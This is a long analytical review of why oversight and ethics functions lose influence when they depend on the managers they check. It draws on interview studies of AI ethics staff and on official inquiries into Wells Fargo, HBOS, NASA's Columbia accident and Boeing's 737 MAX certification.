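Ali and colleagues call the people they interviewed "ethics entrepreneurs" because they try to change an institution from within and must rely on persuasion. Four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees.

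Product managers controlled the time and money that ethics work required, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Testing whether a model treats groups equally may require a company to pay for new data and assign someone to analyse it. If nobody had budgeted for this, the ethics worker had to persuade the product team to pay. Kate, who had held several such jobs, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Dave, who worked in a trust and safety team, found out in advance which members of a product team had the most influence, so they would be in the room when he presented his results.

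These methods sometimes worked, but ethics staff spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't. The products they examined therefore depended partly on which teams were friendly. This is a bad way to choose products, because managers with something to hide have the most reason to be unfriendly.

Metrics were another obstacle. Many companies use a "North Star" metric, a headline figure such as revenue or monthly users, to direct everyone's work. James, a doctoral student, interned at a large company that made money by keeping users engaged. He was assigned to measure the benefits of adding friction, changes that would slow users down to make the company's AI products more responsible. To persuade managers, his team had to show that the company would lose more money without the change than with it, and he saw no evidence that strong while he was there.

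A hypothetical example shows why this standard is so hard to meet. Suppose a change would cost a company $10 million a year in lost engagement but remove a 1-in-100 chance each year of a $2 billion disaster. On average, the change would save $20 million a year, twice its cost. But the company can measure the lost $10 million within weeks, while the 1-in-100 figure is only an estimate. If managers accept only firm evidence, they will reject the change, and they will appear to have been right in most years because no disaster will have happened.

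Engineers also wanted numerical targets from the ethics staff. When one interviewee recommended software to measure how a model performed for different groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no good answer. A team that invents a pass mark will get more cooperation but risks means-ends decoupling.

### How reorganizations damage ethics work

Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed complained about frequent reorganizations. The researchers connect these with Agile, a style of software development in which teams divide work into small tasks, release products quickly and often change direction. James thought managers treated the organization chart like a website, constantly testing small changes to see which version performed better.

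His own team had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what earlier staff had learned, which would have helped him do his job and avoid repeating past projects. The changes also threatened relationships that ethics staff had spent a long time building.

The intern's account is limited evidence because he arrived without contacts, left after three months and may have come at an unusually chaotic time. But other interviewees raised the same problem, and some said reorganizations were stressful for product teams too. If so, managers were probably not singling out ethics staff.

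A reorganization can still hurt an ethics team more than other departments. If a company's lawyers have to approve every product, a new product manager has to consult them even if she has never met them. An ethics worker who relied on the previous manager's goodwill has to start again. An ethics team can therefore lose much of its influence in a reorganization that does not move the team, and an outsider who follows only the team's position on the organization chart would miss this.

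James's experience also suggests a limit to Nickerson and Zenger's defence of frequent restructuring. Their defence relies on friendships and habits outlasting the old structure, and a team with a new boss every month has little chance to form any.

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people during a wave of layoffs, and some of them lost their jobs before or after the interview. One said that executives could wipe out an ethics team's work overnight. One company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a colleague was informally asked to carry on part of the work as a volunteer, so the company could have truthfully said that the work was continuing.

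The same study offers some evidence for putting ethics staff close to engineers. Many of its participants worked inside product or engineering groups, and those who knew what product teams were planning could concentrate on the riskiest projects. But closeness did not guarantee early involvement. An applied scientist said that when their team joined several product teams for in-depth projects, each product team called them in at a different stage and gave them a different amount of information.

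### Personal risk

Ali and colleagues conclude that when a company has no procedure for stopping a launch, the risk falls on the individuals who volunteer to ask for a stop. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said it was dangerous to call loudly for "more brakes" because the process had no place for them. Dave, who had started his company's work on AI ethics, left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch, and would then have had to act as a whistleblower without any protection.

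Interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalized groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, felt she had to speak up about harm and stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

These departures matter because recoupling, in Tilcsik's account, depends on committed staff staying. If a technology company's most committed ethics staff are also the most likely to burn out or leave, recoupling may never progress far.

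### Ethics that can pass as something else

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues studied eight American technology companies and found what they call "minimum viable ethics", in which a company does the ethics work that it can also justify on other grounds. They adapted the phrase from "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that customers will accept.

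The law was the most effective of these grounds. One participant said that a single lawyer declaring something a legal requirement would override any number of unhappy executives. Another, a manager on an ethics team, said that fairness work had "virtually no way" forward if it clearly harmed the product and there was no near-term legal risk.

Ethics staff also presented their work as a way to improve the product. This worked for problems that affected many users, such as false or offensive answers from a language model, but did little for small groups. One engineer wanted to promote local content that would help people take part in civic life. The product team resisted because this content was too small a share of the total to affect the team's main goals.

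Ethics staff had more control than usual during crises such as elections, unrest or bursts of bad publicity. Companies let them make changes quickly at such times, and some of the changes lasted. One team's method for sorting sensitive content during crises grew into a broader project.

By this logic, an AI company should readily pay for safety work that makes a chatbot more reliable, since customers notice the improvement. Work on rare catastrophes would need a law, a major customer or a recent scare to justify it. Safety staff who moved into a product division might keep their jobs and budgets but do more work on reliability and less on catastrophes. One team in the study underwent a similar change when its focus shifted from transparency and explanation to legal compliance. A member complained that the team now did what was right for the company and its regulators, not for the people using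 the company's products.

Ahlawat and colleagues also found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. A participant whose team had added a fairness measure to the company's testing system said, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Product teams could also obstruct the measuring. One ethics team could not get access to the version of a product that customers would use, so it wrote its own software to collect the product's output.

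At some companies, ethics review was optional at first, and ethics staff went from team to team asking people to take part. With senior leaders' support, it became a required part of releasing a product. Named reviewers then approved each stage, teams had to make the most important fixes before release, and some executives read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its best results.

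Even a compulsory review could leave the decision with the product team. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures joined work on an important launch and was told that it would ship in three months, whatever the ethics team found. A required review helps ethics staff get heard, but they cannot delay a launch unless the company also lets them refuse approval.

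In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team accepted the ethics team's stricter advice for some parts of the system, but refused to limit a feature that it hoped would sell, which was the most commercially important point in the dispute.

Several participants in the study did not want more authority. They thought their job was to supply information and that product managers should make the final decision, because managers also had to consider costs and benefits to users. This may be a sensible view of their expertise, or they may have adjusted their ambitions to what the company allowed. In either case, such staff might seldom use a veto if the company gave them one.

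Rakova and colleagues studied the same kind of work in 2021. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, the main obstacles Rakova's team found were weak, unaccountable decision-making and a haphazard choice of projects in reaction to events. Rakova's team also described the practices that ethics staff hoped to see. By 2023, some companies had adopted some of these practices, such as formal reviews and shared tools. Authority over products seems to have changed much less. The comparison is rough because the two studies were not designed to follow the same people over time.

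### The dispute over privacy officers

Companies created privacy departments long before AI ethics teams, and Ahlawat and colleagues describe how scholars still disagree about what those departments achieved. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that privacy staff, from front-line workers to chief privacy officers, had established new norms at their companies with the help of internal audits and dedicated engineering teams. The legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that companies constrain these workers so tightly that their work ends up serving corporate surveillance.

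Waldman's explanation extends Edelman's work on equal-opportunity offices to privacy law. European law, for example, allows a company to process personal data only if it has at least one of six justifications. One is the company's "legitimate interests", a term the law barely explains, so the company's own staff are the first to define it. Companies respond with privacy policies, reviews and extensive paperwork, which judges may eventually accept as compliance.

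Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose a chief privacy officer sets up her company's first audit team, and the audits lead engineers to document every use of personal data. She can fairly say she has changed how the company works. But if the company still collects as much data as before, Waldman would also be right to say that its customers are no better protected. A researcher who talks mainly to privacy chiefs will hear about the audits, while one who talks to engineers may hear that the audits made little difference to what they built.

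To find out whether Bamberger and Mulligan or Waldman is closer to the truth, a researcher would have to compare what privacy staff asked for with what the company released, across many products. Interviews can provide examples of success and failure but not the proportion of each. The studies of AI ethics have the same limitation. A reader could cite the compulsory reviews that Ahlawat and colleagues found in support of Bamberger and Mulligan, or the launch that was going ahead whatever the review found in support of Waldman.

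Law draws attention to a problem. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Privacy ranked first in all four studies that compared practitioners' priorities, which the reviewers connect with privacy regulation. They also suspect that responsible AI work may already be heading towards the empty compliance that Edelman and Waldman describe.

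### The people who are missing

The three main interview studies include very little from line managers. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew personally at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their own company. Six replies are too few to show how common this is, but the result is surprising because such teams are supposed to examine these managers' products. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed ten product or project managers, but these managers worked on AI ethics themselves.

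Ali and colleagues also spoke to Siva, a director at a large company, who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He thought the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely came up, although academics had publicly criticized its algorithms for racial bias. He also pointed out, reasonably, that a small team cannot audit everything a large company makes.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports on a technology organization that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI procedures. The researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed two people who championed the procedures and three data scientists who were supposed to follow them. They had planned to improve the organization's templates and checklists, but decided the more urgent problem was that staff felt the procedures had little to do with them and resisted using them. Findings from one organization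 may not apply elsewhere, but the researchers could watch what people did as well as hear what they said.

It is hard to say which way the choice of interviewees biases the results. People with a grievance may be keener to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are. But confidentiality agreements keep other people silent, and the companies with the most to hide may have the strictest agreements. Researchers also tend to find interviewees through earlier interviewees, who are likely to recommend people they agree with.

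More interviews of the same kind would not remove these biases. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. More than 120 of the 161 reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint is therefore unlikely to be limited to a few companies, but if researchers recruited similar people in similar ways for most of the studies, the findings could all share the same error. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two used controlled experiments.

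The review also finds some improvement. In earlier studies, responsible AI work often depended on individual volunteers, while studies since 2023 describe more specialized jobs, established procedures and regular documentation. In one study, 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 felt that the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Deng and colleagues have all published studies of this kind, and several work at Microsoft, which may help them understand such companies but also gives them a stake in how the industry looks.

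### Safety staff at frontier AI developers

Most of these interviews concern fairness, transparency and harmful content in ordinary products. They contain much less about the teams that test for catastrophic risks at frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable models. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies researchers should study next, and say that access to staff remains a serious constraint.

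The findings could be too pessimistic for AI developers. A developer may recruit researchers partly on its reputation for safety, and its evaluators may work on the same models and problems as everyone else, which would give them more standing than a fairness team at a social media company. The findings could also be too optimistic, because an evaluator may have to argue for a delay over a harm that has never happened, while a fairness team can sometimes show that a product already treats a group of users badly.

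In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming of generative AI, which means attacking a model to discover how it might cause harm. They found that organizational resistance and inertia made the work less effective, and that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. Like many of the American ethics staff, they want red teaming done throughout development. But more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and the group included university researchers and outside contractors as well as company staff.

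Scientists at frontier companies will sometimes talk to researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, conducted in August and September 2025 under a promise of anonymity. Participants included at least seven research scientists at frontier companies and four who had left such companies. The interviews dealt mainly with whether AI will automate AI research but also covered how companies decide what to deploy. The same approach could presumably work with safety evaluators.

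Evaluators might still hold back. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that a frontier company's employees might not be frank with outside reviewers because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement or creating legal trouble. They may also gain financially if a model is released or the company's value rises, so honest criticism could cost them and their colleagues money. The paper suggests anonymous surveys, interviews that employees can trust to be anonymous, and protection for whistleblowers. A company can offer its staff all of these, but an academic can offer only anonymity, which is hard to guarantee to someone on a team of ten.

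*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), the most recent of these studies, compares four organizations that had public commitments to responsible AI and formal structures to carry them out. It distinguishes the visibility of ethics work from its influence, and finds that the influence was unstable and often gave way when competition made a launch seem urgent. Four cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that the best time to judge a safety team's influence is just after a rival has released a better model.

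Researchers would learn more by interviewing an evaluator and a product manager separately about the same launch, then comparing their accounts with the dates and documents. After the next reorganization, they would ask whether the evaluator still heard about new models as early as before and whether the new manager had ever called the evaluator.

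## Official inquiries into oversight placed under line management

Official investigators can read internal emails, whereas interviewers usually have to rely on ethics workers' accounts of what happened before a launch. Investigators have read such emails at two banks, a space agency and an aircraft manufacturer, each after a scandal or disaster. In all four, the people who checked the work depended in some way on the managers who ran it, and insiders knew of the problem well before the public did.

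### Wells Fargo

Between 2011 and early 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales abuses such as opening accounts without customers' permission. Branch staff had to meet sales goals that the bank's leaders expected only half the regions to reach. After the bank settled with regulators in September 2016, its independent directors hired a law firm, which interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors published the findings in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

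Each division's group risk officer reported to the division's head, with a weaker secondary reporting line (a "dotted line") to the central risk department. Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for the branch network, therefore worked for Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the network and was responsible for its sales goals. Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, could ask questions and take problems to the chief executive or the board, but he could not order a division to change anything. Managers favored this arrangement because they believed that the people closest to a business could manage its risks best, and they thought the approach had helped the bank come through the 2008 financial crisis.

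By 2012, the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum had fallen below 80%, from about 90% in 2005, which suggested that staff were selling accounts people did not want. Loughlin suspected this and asked the branch network's managers whether their goals led to poor sales and high staff turnover. He got a presentation full of jargon in reply.

Tolstedt tightly controlled information. She told a regional leader to stop talking to Loughlin. When Loughlin wanted her head of human resources to discuss staff turnover with a risk committee, she objected, and he postponed the session. Witnesses said Russ Anderson filtered what reached the bank's other control staff. When the central risk department wanted a slide on the current state of sales abuses, she preferred to tell the committee aloud because regulators would read the slides. In May 2015,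 the board's risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals in the branch network. The presentation it received mentioned 230, but the true figure for 2014 alone was 1,327.

The directors blamed the decentralized structure and a culture of deference to the divisions. Their evidence supports this, but it also shows that people outside Tolstedt's control misjudged the problem. The chief operational risk officer, who worked in the central department, knew of roughly 1,000 dismissals a year and thought the number was low for such a large workforce. Internal auditors found that the controls they examined were largely effective. The bank's lawyers looked at the cost of lawsuits by dismissed employees, which had come to less than $1 million over a year and a half. Loughlin reported the issue to the board in early 2014, but by December he was telling the head of the risk committee that there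 was a "good story" on it. He also reviewed whether the branch network's leaders should lose pay for 2014 and decided that they should not, though he considered it a close call.

Loughlin would probably have learned the dismissal figures sooner if Russ Anderson had reported to him, but he or somebody else would still have had to see the dismissals as a symptom of the sales goals. Regional sales leaders, who were line managers, made that argument most persistently. The unit whose reports helped trigger the bank's 2013 investigation in Los Angeles was also part of the branch network, where it could see unusual patterns in customers' accounts.

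The directors were also investigating a failure they had contributed to. Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that they had failed to get at its root causes. The directors did concede that they should have centralized the risk function earlier and insisted on more detailed plans from management.

In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from its divisions to the central risk department and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Group risk officers now report to the chief risk officer. The bank also abolished its sales goals, which may have mattered more than the reorganization. The share of new accounts that customers used had been rising since 2013 and exceeded 95% by 2016, so much of the improvement came before the reorganization could have had a large effect.

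The move to central control did not satisfy the bank's supervisors. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and risk management. Both parties' staff on the House Financial Services Committee sharply criticized the repair work, though they disagreed about much else. The Republicans wrote that the bank's previous management and board had failed to repair the damage. The Democrats (2020) accused the bank's leaders of putting financial considerations ahead of fixing the problems regulators had identified. They also accused the chief risk officer of wanting to limit compensation to customers and to manipulate regulators. If that is true, a risk chief with a line to the board had adopted line management's aims, as Pernell and her colleagues believe happened at other banks.

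The Federal Reserve lifted its limit on Wells Fargo's growth in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended its enforcement action in March 2026, after two outside reviews and nearly a decade of work (Federal Reserve, 2026). That left the bank with no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years (Bloomberg, 2026, *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years*). The next chief risk officer will be Scott Powell, whom the chief executive had hired to help fix the regulatory problems (Wack, 2026, *Latest leadership shuffle shows Wells Fargo is in new phase*). The central risk function has lasted about ten years, but for seven of them the bank could not grow unless it satisfied its supervisor. The bank has had only a few months to show what it will do without that pressure.

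### HBOS

HBOS was formed in 2001 when Halifax, a British mortgage lender, merged with the Bank of Scotland. It failed in October 2008 and needed public money to survive. A parliamentary commission later estimated that its Corporate Division's loans lost about £25 billion, a fifth of the division's lending, and that business in Ireland and Australia lost another £14.5 billion. The Commission called the risk function a cardinal weakness and held that this weakness was "a matter of design, not accident", according to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management and the Board”* (2013). Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later published a longer account, *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015).

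Each division's risk team reported to the head of that division, and the team's pay depended on the division's performance. A central department, Group Risk, was supposed to oversee these teams. Its director reported to the chief executive and sat on the executive committee. However, Jo Dawson, who became the first group risk director in January 2005, told the Commission that the role had influence but no authority, and that her department could not veto any decision.

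Group Risk identified weak controls in the Australian business but could not get the managers there to fix them. In late 2008, risk staff struggled to persuade senior management that the Corporate Division should set aside more money for bad loans. The board received growing lists of very large loans to companies with poor credit ratings, but the regulators found no evidence that the directors challenged the division's head about them.

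Three people without a background in risk held the post in three years, starting with Dawson, who came from sales. To reassure the regulator about Dawson, the chief executive, James Crosby, explained that she had to succeed in the job to move on to a more senior one. But the Commission, in a passage that appears in Bright Law's *Case study*, wrote that the risk directors were weakened by knowing that their career prospects lay elsewhere in the bank. A risk director who hopes to run a division next year has good reason to stay on friendly terms with current division heads. The usual signs of independence would not reveal this problem, because a firm can give a risk director a direct line to the board and still fill the post with people who expect to move to other jobs in the firm.

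Some of the central department's checks were also too shallow. It reviewed a sample of loans after the bank had made them, and checked only whether staff had followed the approval process. This was means-ends decoupling, since staff could follow the process while the loans got worse. When lending reached the limit for an industry, the bank typically raised the limit. Group Risk also spent much of its time helping the bank qualify for new international capital rules.

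All the divisions had this structure, but the ruinous losses came from Corporate, International and Treasury, while Retail avoided losses on that scale. One difference was that many senior managers and central risk staff had worked in retail banking and could argue with the people who ran it. An internal auditor recalled that the only people who really understood one complicated business in corporate lending were those who worked in it. Oversight staff need to understand a business as well as be independent of it, and their independence makes that understanding harder to get.

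HBOS also dismissed Paul Moore, who was head of regulatory risk throughout 2004. The bank announced his departure that November, shortly after deciding to appoint Dawson above him. Moore told the regulator that he had been dismissed for doing his job well. HBOS then had KPMG, its own external auditor, investigate, and one of the two KPMG partners involved had previously worked with Moore. KPMG found nothing to show that Dawson was unfit for the post. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, it also seems to have concluded that Moore was not dismissed for being too robust.

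Moore has never accepted the bank's account. City AM reported in *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* that he told the Commission people in checking roles had faced threatening behaviour. He also accused Crosby of trying to rewrite history, according to Fraser's *HBOS whistleblower hits back at James Crosby’s claims*. Others have taken Moore's side, including van Deventer (2009), who wrote in *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* that the bank's managers ignored his warning and punished him for it.

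In December 2004, Moore complained to the regulator about resistance to challenge in Retail. The usual account omits that he also reported good relations with the other divisions, which later caused the bank to fail. His dismissal is therefore poor evidence that HBOS removed the one person who would have stopped the bad loans. The dismissal did do lasting damage to the risk function. By the end of 2005, the three most senior and best-qualified people responsible for risk had left.

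An earlier reform had depended on these people, and their departure undid it. In January 2004 the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, told HBOS that its controls lagged behind the industry's. It raised the bank's required capital ratio from 9.0% to 9.5% and ordered a review by the accountants PwC. PwC judged that the structure was generally working well but could succeed only if the central functions had "teeth". In December, the month Moore left, the regulator removed the extra capital requirement and expressed confidence in the calibre of the risk and audit staff.

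After HBOS failed, Lloyds took it over, so there is no way to know whether HBOS would have kept a stronger risk function. The lasting change was to British law. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has made named executives personally accountable for specified parts of a bank, including risk. In 2025 the government proposed making the regime less burdensome.

### NASA and its independent technical authority

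During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth sixteen days later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) investigated NASA's organization as well as the foam strike.

NASA set up a headquarters safety office after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. That office made policy but did not direct the staff who checked the shuttle. Those staff got most of their funding from the Shuttle Program, which also had to keep to the launch schedule. NASA assured the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of trouble. The Board rejected this description in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* and found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without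 supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to produce it.

Engineers and managers had known for years that foam came off the tank and hit the shuttle, and they had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. Safety staff attended the meetings where this happened and raised no independent challenge. Unlike the central risk staff at Wells Fargo, from whom the business line had withheld information, NASA's safety staff heard much the same discussion as everyone else. The most worried people were engineers working for the program.

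Cuts to the shuttle program, as well as how the safety staff were funded, may have contributed to their passivity. John Logsdon, a member of the investigation board, told PBS that the shuttle's budget and workforce had both fallen by 40% during the 1990s, leaving too little margin for safe operation. Even a fully independent safety office would have been short of people.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a separate engineering authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers, which allow flights that don't meet them. It also wanted a safety organization with direct authority over safety staff at every level, according to Spaceflight Now. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, quoted by Warwick in Flight International. The board predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes. But *Organizational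 Structure*, a NASA review of how the findings applied across the agency, restated the central criticism that safety and engineering staff lacked authority and independence.

In late 2004, NASA created an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. The chief engineer gave "warrants" to specialists in particular systems and disciplines. A program manager who wanted to fly with a part that did not meet its specification needed a warrant holder's approval, and warrant holders did not depend on the program for their funding.

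For *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson worked with Dulac and other colleagues to build a computer model of the shuttle program and study how the new authority might fail. The model represented how factors such as pressure to launch, spending on safety, the skill of safety staff and the authority's standing with other engineers affect one another over time.

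Success can strengthen an authority of this kind. If it makes good decisions, respected engineers want to join it, and its decisions get better. But success can also weaken it through a slower chain of events:

1. The authority prevents serious incidents for several years.
2. Senior managers conclude that the safety problem is under control, and they turn their attention and money to the schedule.
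3. The best engineers leave for more prestigious work, and less influential people replace them.
4. Program managers win more of the arguments over waivers, and the risk of an accident rises.

The researchers ran the model 200 times with different assumptions about the authority. In about three-quarters of the runs, the authority remained effective for a long time. In the rest, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed, after which risk rose and accidents followed. Waivers started to accumulate only after the risk had grown, so an organization that tracked the number of waivers would notice the risk late. An AI company that counts exceptions to its own launch rules could have the same problem.

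These proportions depend on the equations the researchers chose, and nobody can rerun NASA's history to check them, so they don't mean that a real authority has a one-in-four chance of collapse. The simulation is more useful for showing that an authority can lose its influence simply because managers get used to the absence of accidents, without an enemy or a reorganization. Cyert and March's theory that firms attend to one goal at a time would predict something similar.

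Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA dropped the warrant system before it had run long enough to be tested. Rules issued in 2007 spread technical authority across engineers, safety staff and medical staff, most of whom worked at NASA's field centres. An engineer with this authority could work alongside a shuttle or spacecraft team every day while reporting through the centre's engineering department and drawing pay from a budget the team did not control. If the engineer and the program manager disagreed, each could appeal up a separate reporting chain as far as the administrator.

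This partly returned oversight to line management, and there is a good case for it. The warrant holders had been a few specialists spread across a huge agency, whereas the centres had whole departments of engineers who knew the hardware. The arrangement resembles the Basel Committee's for compliance staff who work in business units but report to someone outside them. But a centre's director also wants the centre to win and keep major projects, so the separation is less complete than the investigators had wanted.

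The technical authority still exists in NASA's rules, which makes it one of the longest-lived reforms in any of these cases. Its effect on safety is harder to judge. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to complete before flying again, and the next shuttle shed another large piece of foam, according to BTW Media. NASA then flew the shuttle until 2011 without losing a crew. But even if nothing had improved since the first 113 flights, in which two shuttles were lost, the chance of completing the last 22 safely would have been about two in three.

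### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee published the results of an 18-month investigation.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, authorizes employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve much of a new aircraft's design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to it directly. Under a system it adopted in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, the manufacturer selected and managed them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system. Unlike the Wells Fargo risk officers, the Boeing employees represented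 a government agency, yet a Boeing manager decided their pay.

According to the committee's staff, more than two years before the crashes, at least one of these engineers asked what would happen if the sensor failed or the software activated repeatedly, the problems that later caused the crashes. His colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not take them to the FAA. Boeing also did not tell the FAA that one of its own pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator test, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic.

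Pressure from managers may explain part of this silence. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the authorized employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Ordinary misjudgement may also explain some of it, since Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognize the fault within a few seconds and correct it. The FAA was not fully independent of Boeing either. The committee's staff described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

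In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the authorized employees individually and made it illegal for a supervisor at the manufacturer to interfere with their work. Boeing also changed how it managed these employees. An expert panel created by the same law interviewed more than 250 people and reported to the FAA in February 2024. It found that Boeing's restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Managers could still punish an authorized employee through salary decisions and the rankings that determine who loses a job in a downturn. Employees were also often confused about how to report safety concerns.

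In June 2025 the FAA gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to certify on the agency's behalf. That September it let the company resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the FAA had taken away in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which would let the FAA easily compare the company's work with its own.

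Also in September 2025, the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the colleague had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Congress had outlawed such interference almost three years earlier, which did not prevent the alleged pressure but gave the FAA grounds to penalize it. The allegation also gives outsiders a rare dated record of a disagreement between an oversight function and line management.

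### Rules on independence and access to the board

Bank supervisors had identified the problem before HBOS collapsed and before the Wells Fargo scandal broke. In its 2005 paper on compliance, the Basel Committee called for the compliance function to be independent. As a safeguard, it recommended that compliance staff who work inside a business also report to the head of compliance.

The Wells Fargo case shows a gap in that formula. Russ Anderson could have used her second reporting line when Tolstedt resisted her, but that dotted line gave Loughlin little control over her. If a firm relies on two reporting lines, it matters a great deal which manager sets the officer's pay and can remove her. The same gap appeared at Boeing, where authorized employees could contact the FAA but depended on Boeing for their salaries.

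The US Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult when they sentence a company, recommend lower fines for companies that had an effective compliance and ethics program. Since 2004, the guidelines have specified that the person who runs the program day to day should have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees.

A company normally loses its credit for a compliance program if senior executives took part in the crime. Since a 2010 amendment, it can keep the credit if the head of compliance reports directly to the board, the program discovered the offence before outsiders did, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody responsible for compliance was involved. Reporting directly means being allowed to speak to the board in person about any suspected crime, and doing so at least once a year about how well the program works.

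The credit takes three points off a company's culpability score. On a base fine of $100 million, the guidelines recommend a fine of $100 million to $200 million for a company with a score of five, and $40 million to $80 million for one with a score of two.

Only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced between 1992 and 2021 received this credit, according to the US Sentencing Commission. This may be because hardly any programs work, or because companies with good programs commit fewer crimes or settle with prosecutors before sentencing. The guidelines probably have more influence through those negotiations and through the lawyers who advise boards than through fines. The equal-opportunity offices Edelman studied spread in the same way. It is also far easier for a prosecutor to confirm that a compliance chief meets with the board than to confirm that the board listens.

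Access to the board would not have been enough in these cases. Loughlin regularly spoke to Wells Fargo's directors, but for a time he gave them good news because he believed it. HBOS's group risk director sat on the executive committee.

### Mergers that leave no inquiry

Official inquiries follow disasters, so they leave out banks whose risk officers worked for the lending division and whose loans turned out well. Suppose that 800 firms out of 1,000 place their oversight staff under line management and 200 keep them separate, and that 1% of each group suffers a disaster. Investigators will write eight reports about firms with oversight under line management and two about firms with separate oversight. Someone who reads all ten could conclude that the first arrangement is four times as dangerous, although it made no difference. To avoid this mistake, a reader would need to know how common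 each arrangement is among firms that had no disaster, which the statistical studies of banks try to establish.

Hindsight can also distort these inquiries. An investigator who knows what disaster occurred and has 35 million documents to search can find the email that predicted it. Firms where nothing went wrong may have just as many emails from worried staff in their files.

The inquiries are better evidence of how a warning got lost than of how often this happens. Comparisons within a single case are also useful, because they don't depend on which firms had a disaster. For example, HBOS's divisions shared a structure but had very different losses, which suggests that reporting lines alone don't explain the losses.

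Some merged arrangements have a good record. Wells Fargo's managers could cite the bank's survival of the 2008 financial crisis, but surviving a crisis in mortgages and derivatives is weak evidence of whether branch staff were opening false accounts. The evidence from aviation is stronger. Manufacturers' employees have approved designs for the FAA for decades, and American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Many other safeguards contributed to that record, so it cannot prove that delegation is safe, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that delegation is bound to fail. There is also a practical argument for delegation, since the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself.

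The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program is the best-documented case for integration. The Columbia investigators held it up as an example to NASA. Its director, Admiral Frank Bowman, told Congress in October 2003 that each engineer and manager was responsible for the safety of their own work, and that the program did not leave safety to a separate department that tried to impose its views on everyone else. The Navy has run reactors in its ships since the 1950s without a reactor accident.

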